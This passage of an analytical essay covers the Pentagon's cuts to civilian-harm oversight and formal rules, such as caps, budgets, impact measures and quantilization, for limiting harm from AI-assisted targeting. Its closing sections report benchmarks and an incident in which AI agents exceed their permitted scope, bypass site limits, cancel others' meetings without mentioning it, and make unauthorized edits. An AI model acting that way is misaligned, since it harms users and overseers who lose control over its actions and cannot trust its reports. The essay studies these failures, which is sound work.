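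Hegseth cut the center anyway, from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. Two defense officials told Turse that the center still had nine people in July 2026 and that they could not investigate major incidents such as the strike on the school in Minab. The center was also developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

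The Pentagon's inspector general examined the plan in *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026), published in May. DoW stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The inspector general found that officials had effectively been shutting down parts of the plan, possibly in violation of federal law, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). The Pentagon had proposed in May 2025 that Congress repeal the law, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, but made cuts while it was still in force. "You are in violation of the law right now," Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader.

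The inspector general also noted that the military had stopped funding a database of civilian harm. According to The Intercept (2026), the commander of the war in Iran said on the day the report appeared that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. A former head of harm assessments at the center called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

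The Pentagon still counts some of the civilians it kills. In August 2026 it acknowledged that its operations had killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that 148 of them died in attacks on a port and a detention center in Yemen. The other five died in a strike on a sheikh's home in Sanaa, which local sources said injured him and killed at least three of his children. Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths in that Yemen campaign alone, and the Pentagon's report left out its strikes on boats.

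In 2025, Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, so researchers will have to rely on outside monitors to compare deaths in Somalia before and after the latest rule change.

Rose and Allam reported that in August 2026 the Pentagon was considering partially restoring the program. The United States had helped found an international group on protecting civilians, but the Pentagon sent no delegation when the group met at NATO headquarters in September (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

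The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to software for mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive could then cover systems such as Maven even when a person decides whether to fire.

In the opinion piece *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson (2026) calls the bill a start but wants Congress to add a rule that applies after a strike. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of its data and the approval process, and a public explanation of what the system did. Unlike a cap on expected deaths, this rule would respond to actual deaths, so it could catch harm that the estimate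 missed. But somebody would have to find and count the dead, and the Pentagon has cut the staff and the database for that work.

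## Mathematical constraints and how each fails

A commander can interpret words such as "excessive" and "near certainty", but software that ranks contexts needs a formula. The next table applies four formulas to the contexts from the earlier example, where p is detectability and h is the expected number of bystanders harmed: the home (p = 0.90, h = 5.0), the workplace (0.60, 2.0), the vehicle (0.50, 0.5) and the isolated site (0.30, 0.1).

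| Rule | Formula | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Maximize p − w × h | Home if w is below 0.089, vehicle if it is between 0.089 and 0.5, isolated site if it is between 0.5 and 3 |
| Cap | Maximize p where h is at most 1 | Vehicle |
| Slack | Minimize h where p is at least 0.90 − s | Home if s = 0.2, workplace if s = 0.3, vehicle if s = 0.4 |
| Chance constraint | Maximize p where the chance of harming anyone is at most α | Isolated site if α = 10%, no action if α = 5% |

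Depending on the formula and its setting, the software may choose any of the four contexts or none of them.

### Penalties and caps

A penalty subtracts a price, w, for each bystander the army expects to harm. The home and the vehicle score the same when:

0.90 − 5.0w = 0.50 − 0.5w, so w = 0.40 / 4.5 ≈ 0.089

At that weight, one success outweighs harm to 11.25 bystanders. A designer who set w at 0.05 might believe that the software now took civilians into account, but it would still choose the home, as it did with no penalty. No value of w makes it choose the workplace, which scores higher than the vehicle only when w is below 0.067, where the home scores higher than both. If w is above 3, even the isolated site scores below zero, so the software should not act, provided the designer has made inaction an option.

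A large enough gain can outweigh any penalty. With w set at 0.2, the software picks the vehicle when the target is an ordinary fighter. If the army triples the value of success because the target is a senior commander, the home scores 3 × 0.90 − 0.2 × 5.0 = 1.7 and the vehicle only 1.4. This may be what the army intends, since the law of armed conflict also allows more harm for a greater military advantage. But a unit that prefers to strike the home only has to argue that the target is more than 2.25 times as important as an ordinary fighter.

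Researchers still use penalties in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a harm rate, multiplied by a "risk-aversion factor", from the outcome of each action. It measures the harm rate against a reference action, which the designer can choose or take from existing practice. For surgery, the reference might be a less invasive treatment. In targeting, the choice of reference could decide the result. If the reference is an existing practice of striking men at home, another strike on a home may appear to add no harm.

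A cap is a hard constraint, so the software picks the vehicle no matter how important the man is. But it gives no weight to differences in harm among options below the cap. A cap on expected harm can also allow a small chance of a disaster. A context with a 1 percent chance of killing 50 bystanders has an expected harm of 0.5 deaths, the same as the vehicle, so it also passes.

### Slack and chance constraints

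A slack rule sets a limit, s, on how much detectability the army will give up, and then minimizes harm within that limit. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a slack formulation by Saisubramanian and colleagues, in which an agent prioritizes its assigned task and reduces side effects within an allowed loss of performance. The rule resembles the legal duty to choose the least dangerous of several attacks with a similar military advantage, and s defines what counts as "similar".

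Because the task has priority, the rule sets no maximum on harm. With a slack of 0.2, the software would choose the home whether five people lived there or fifty. Better sensors can also make its choices more harmful. Suppose the slack is 0.4 and analysts discover a very crowded context with a detectability of 0.99. The lowest acceptable detectability rises from 0.50 to 0.59, which rules out the vehicle, so the software chooses the workplace. Expected harm rises from 0.5 to 2.0, even though the software never picks the new context.

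A chance constraint limits the probability of harming anyone at all. The near-certainty standard is similar, though it states its limit in words. To apply such a limit, staff need to know how harm varies around its average. If it follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, the chance of harming at least one bystander is:

1 − e^(−h)

This gives 99 percent for the home, 86 percent for the workplace, 39 percent for the vehicle and just under 10 percent for the isolated site.

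But when people live or travel together, whether one is present is not independent of whether the others are. Suppose the man drives alone nine times out of ten and otherwise has five relatives in the car, all of whom a strike would harm. The expected harm is still 0.5, but the chance of harming anyone is 10 percent instead of 39 percent, so the vehicle meets a 10 percent limit. Staff who use the wrong distribution can get the wrong answer even if every average is correct.

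The constraint also doesn't distinguish between one death and fifty. The context with a 1 percent chance of killing 50 people would pass a 5 percent limit, while the isolated site would fail it even though its expected harm is a fifth as large. An army could add a second limit on the chance of killing ten or more people, but it would have to estimate the probability of much rarer events from even fewer examples.

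### Making uncertainty count against a strike

All four rules treat an estimate as if it were the true harm. A more cautious rule applies the cap to an upper bound, a figure that the true harm should only rarely exceed. Suppose staff estimate the harm at the home as 0.8 because they have seen few people there, but they cannot rule out a family of five. The upper bound is then 5.0, and the home fails a cap of 1.0. For the vehicle on an open road, where a camera can see the whole scene, they might estimate 0.5 with an upper bound of 0.8, so it passes. Under this rule, not knowing who is present counts against acting, as it did when troops in Afghanistan had to presume that a compound was civilian.

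Staff need evidence to lower the bound. Suppose investigators have checked n houses that looked empty on video and found that all of them really were. With 95 percent confidence, the share of such houses that hold families could still be as high as:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After ten checks that find no family, the bound is 26 percent. If a family has ten members and a strike would harm them all, the bound on expected harm is 2.6. It falls below 1.0 only after 29 checks without finding a family. An army cannot do this calculation if it never visits the houses it has struck or counts the dead, or if the earlier houses were unlike the next one.

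The bound also covers only errors that staff have considered. If an old file describes a school as part of a naval base, staff may add a generous margin to the number of sailors and still not count the children at the school.

A longer list of contexts also makes it more likely that one passes by mistake. Suppose each bound has a 5 percent chance of being too low, and the list contains ten crowded contexts that should all fail. If the errors are independent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one context passes. As in the optimizer's curse, choosing among many estimates favors the ones that are wrong. Staff can reduce this risk by dividing the permitted error by the number of contexts. If each bound has only a 0.5 percent chance of being too low, the chance that any of the ten contexts passes is at most 5 percent, even if the errors are related. But staff then need more evidence about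 every context each time the list grows.

Software must also be allowed to abstain. If it must always return a context, it will return the least bad one even when all of them break the rule. When it abstains, the man may escape or carry out an attack. Abstaining also protects bystanders only if the refusal lasts. Suppose staff make a fresh estimate for the same crowded home every day, with a 10 percent chance each day of wrongly passing it. The chance of at least one wrong pass within 30 days is 96 percent. The specialists who "worked and reworked" the Hawija strike until their model gave zero also had repeated chances to get a wrong pass. An army could require staff to combine each new estimate with the earlier ones, so that a favorable result on one day does not erase 29 unfavorable ones.

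### Why limits on each strike do not limit the total

Suppose officers had applied the reported limit of 15 civilian deaths for each junior fighter to all 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked. The permitted total would have been:

15 × 37,000 = 555,000

This is about a quarter of Gaza's prewar population. It is not an estimate of deaths, since no source reports that the army struck everyone on the list or that each strike reached the limit. The IDF denies having such a kill list or assessing collateral damage by category. The calculation shows only that such a limit could fail to protect the population as a whole even if officers always followed it.

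Lower limits have the same weakness. With a cap of one expected death per strike, 37,000 strikes could still kill 37,000 people. If each strike has a 10 percent chance of harming a bystander, and the risks are independent, 20 strikes have an 88 percent chance of harming at least one.

A total budget instead limits the sum of expected harm over a whole campaign. The software chooses at most one context for each target to maximize the sum of p while keeping the sum of h at or below the budget, H. Suppose an army has 100 targets, each with the four contexts in the table, and can attempt one strike on each. With a budget of 50, the best plan is to strike all of them in their vehicles, which gives 50 expected successes. With a budget of 100, it is to strike 89 in their vehicles and 11 at home. Doubling the budget adds only 4.4 expected successes, and the 11 strikes on homes account for more than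 half of the expected harm.

Under a budget, much of the permitted harm can therefore fall on a few families. Adding a cap on each strike would prevent this. With a cap of 1.0, the army would strike all 100 men in their vehicles and leave half of the larger budget unused. Commanders might still treat the unused half as an allowance, or ask for a new budget when the first runs out.

If staff subtract only their own estimates from the budget, they will also exceed it whenever those estimates are too low. A stopping rule instead uses the number of people actually harmed. Suppose staff expect 0.5 bystanders harmed per strike, or ten over 20 strikes. The army could agree in advance to suspend strikes as soon as the count reaches 18. If the estimate is right and the harm follows a Poisson distribution, the chance of reaching 18 within the 20 strikes is about 1.4 percent. If the true average were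 twice the estimate, the chance would be about 70 percent.

But if investigators found only half the people harmed, that chance would drop back to 1.4 percent. A stopping rule therefore needs the same staff and records as Hudson's proposal to suspend an AI system after grave civilian harm. It also acts too late to prevent a single very deadly strike. A lower threshold would trigger the rule sooner, but it would also stop more campaigns whose estimates were sound, especially since family members often die together, which makes the count jump.

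### Protecting things nobody listed

So far, h has covered people harmed directly. A strike might also cut the water supply to a hospital, and if nobody includes that in h, none of these rules will limit it. Researchers have looked for ways to avoid such side effects without listing them all.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that optimizing an incomplete proxy objective can drive the omitted attributes to their minimum. They also proved that this problem disappears if the robot leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it was. Only the listed attributes can then change how well off people are, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain if the proxy values those attributes as people do. But the robot has to avoid affecting a large set of things that nobody has described, which they expect to remain difficult. In the four contexts, the rule would forbid every strike, because every strike puts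 bystanders at some risk.

They also considered letting people revise the objective as the robot works. If the robot wastes no resources and the objective always covers what people care about most at that moment, small steps make people better off. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, which would be hard to ensure in a campaign that strikes more than 1,000 targets in a day.

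Other methods allow some change but penalize it, typically by comparing the world with a baseline in which the agent does nothing (*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, 2026). An early approach rewarded agents for keeping the ability to return to the starting state. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) explains why this fails when the task itself is irreversible. A robot that breaks eggs to make an omelette can no longer return to the starting state, so it loses no further reward if it also sets the kitchen on fire.

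Relative reachability improves on this by asking how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state of the world. In a world without randomness, the penalty for one state is:

max(0, γ^n′ − γ^n)

Here n is the number of steps the agent now needs to reach that state, n′ is the number it would have needed if it had done nothing, and γ, which is between 0 and 1, makes distant states count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the agent's action increases the distance from two steps to five, the penalty is 0.81 − 0.59 = 0.22. If the state becomes unreachable, the penalty is 0.81. A kitchen fire puts far more states out of reach than a broken egg, so the agent's penalty for it is larger.

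Krakovna and colleagues derived a similar measure from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later. Their agent earns a reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. A robot that breaks a vase, for example, cannot later put flowers in it. On its own, this reward can encourage the robot to take food from someone who is eating, so that it can still use the food in future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues therefore made the agent indifferent to tasks that would have become impossible anyway. They proved that this removes the incentive to interfere if the environment is deterministic, meaning that each action has only one possible result.

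Researchers disagree about when the "do nothing" comparison should begin. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, an agent opens a door on its way to a store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. If the comparison restarts at every step, the broken vase becomes the default once the door is open, so the agent has no reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent's actions with doing nothing from the beginning. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) restarts the comparison at each step, to avoid penalizing the agent repeatedly for a single action. In a strike, restarting the comparison after launch could remove any reason to divert a missile when a child appears, since the child's death would already be the default.

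Attainable utility preservation measures changes in what the agent could achieve. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give the reward for taking action a in state s as:

R(s, a) − (λ / N) × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

R is the reward for the assigned task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and N is the number of additional goals. Q_i is how well the agent could pursue goal i after taking the action or after doing nothing. Suppose knocking over a vase lowers one Q value from 0.9 to 0, leaves a second unchanged and raises a third from 0.6 to 0.7. The average absolute change is 0.33, so the penalty is 0.33λ. Because the formula uses absolute values, it penalizes the agent for gaining abilities as well as losing them.

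Turner and colleagues relate this method to a game in which a person reveals the true objective to the agent only later. Until then, the best policy balances the reward the agent expects now against its ability to pursue many possible objectives afterward. They assume the agent eventually learns the true objective, and warn that an agent seeking to keep its own options open might prevent people from correcting it.

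### Why "low impact" is a poor fit for a strike

Attainable utility preservation and the future-task method protect the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* points out. A drone can still fly to the same places and track the same cars after a strike kills a family. If its additional goals concern only these abilities, the family's deaths might not reduce its reward.

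If a designer describes the world in enough detail that each person's survival counts, the target's death counts too. Suppose a measure adds one unit of impact for each person killed, each success kills the target, and h is the expected number of bystander deaths. The expected impact is then p + h, which is 1.0 for the vehicle and 0.4 for the isolated site. In a fifth context, an empty stretch of desert, p is 0.90 and h is zero, so the expected impact is 0.9. A limit of 0.5 would forbid the strike in the desert, the only context that puts no bystander at risk, and allow the one at the isolated site.

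If the designer excludes the target's death from the measure, the measure depends on correct identification. If the army has mistaken Tomas, the phone repairer, for a fighter, the measure would give his death no weight. Low-impact measures suit tasks that people can complete while changing very little, such as moving a box across a room. The goal of a strike is itself a large and irreversible change, so someone has to specify which destruction to allow.

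### Choosing less aggressively

Quantilization, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how hard a system optimizes. It starts with a base distribution, which assigns probabilities to actions that people already consider reasonably safe. The system ranks those actions by its objective, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, and chooses at random from those.

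Suppose cautious officers choose the home 5 percent of the time, the workplace 15 percent, the vehicle 50 percent and the isolated site 30 percent. On average, their choices put 0.83 bystanders at risk and have a detectability of 0.475. If q is 0.5, the software keeps all of the home and workplace choices and 30 of the 50 percentage points for the vehicle. It then doubles these shares so that they add up to 100 percent, which gives the home 10 percent, the workplace 30 percent and the vehicle 60 percent. Average detectability rises to 0.57, and the average number of bystanders at risk rises to 1.4. Software that always picks the most detectable context would put 5.0 at risk.

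Keeping only a fraction q can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If harm is never negative, it follows that:

expected harm ≤ (expected harm under the base distribution) / q

Here the limit is 0.83 / 0.5 = 1.66. It holds for any kind of harm, including kinds that nobody listed, and the software does not need to estimate h. Adding a hundred crowded contexts to the list would barely change the limit if the officers would almost never choose them.

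But quantilization is only as safe as its base distribution. Suppose an army bases the distribution on its past choices, which were the home 80 percent of the time, the workplace 10 percent, and the vehicle and isolated site 5 percent each. With q at 0.5, the software always chooses the home, and the guaranteed limit is about 8.5 bystanders. The limit also applies to each choice separately, so the expected harm adds up. In the cautious example, 1,000 choices would still put an expected 1,400 bystanders at risk. Since the method chooses at random, it will also sometimes select the home when a safer context would have been nearly as good.

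### From gridworlds to agents with real tools

Researchers first tested impact measures in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves from square to square. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, a reward for reversibility failed to prevent side effects when the task required an irreversible action. Their future-task reward led to interference until they added the baseline, after which the agent avoided both side effects and interference. Turner and colleagues used boards where an agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a pacing person. They chose these boards partly because they could calculate the best actions exactly, which they could not do even in SafeLife, a larger simulation.

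Recent tests measure whether language models that can edit files, send email and book meetings also cause harm when they complete their tasks. The tests do not involve weapons, so their error rates are weak evidence about targeting.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four advanced coding agents on 150 harmless requests, checking for both the requested result and a particular harmful side effect. In one task, an agent had to append one file to another without adding the same text twice if the script ran again. It succeeded by emptying the source file. On average, the agents completed 95.1 percent of tasks, but only 37.0 percent without causing the specified harm. Chen and colleagues selected tasks on which weaker agents had already caused harm, so these rates do not represent everyday use. Human reviewers judged only 84 percent of a sample of 25 tasks to be valid.

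Tests with resource conflicts are closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which a robot takes resources from whatever its objective omits. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks that needed something already in use, such as disk space or a meeting room. Across 17 models, the agent completed its own task and made the existing one fail in 44.5 percent of runs. One agent cancelled a team's recurring meeting to book the room for clients. In 31.9 percent of these takeovers, the agent's final message mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it. An instruction to leave existing tasks alone reduced the takeovers but did not eliminate them, so it did not work as a hard constraint.

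In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that removing the statement of permitted scope from otherwise identical requests raised the share of Claude Code runs with actions outside that scope from 0.0 to 17.1 percent. A test that spells out every limit may therefore make agents look safer than they are when a user doesn't state the limits. The software around the model had an even larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its scope in 1.1 percent of runs under a framework that asks before continuing, and in as many as 27.7 percent under more permissive ones.

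According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use, and the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and recorded any change to an email, calendar or support ticket that the user had not authorized. Such changes occurred in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. They were most common when a request was ambiguous, for example when two emails fit the user's request to forward one. The models made an unauthorized change in 38.8 percent of the ambiguous cases, although they had been instructed to ask instead of guessing.

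In a smaller test with three models, a policy that required confirmation cut the rate of unauthorized changes by 52 to 71 percent. It also lowered the task completion rate by 13 to 17 percentage points. A developer who measured only task completion would see that loss and miss the drop in unauthorized changes.
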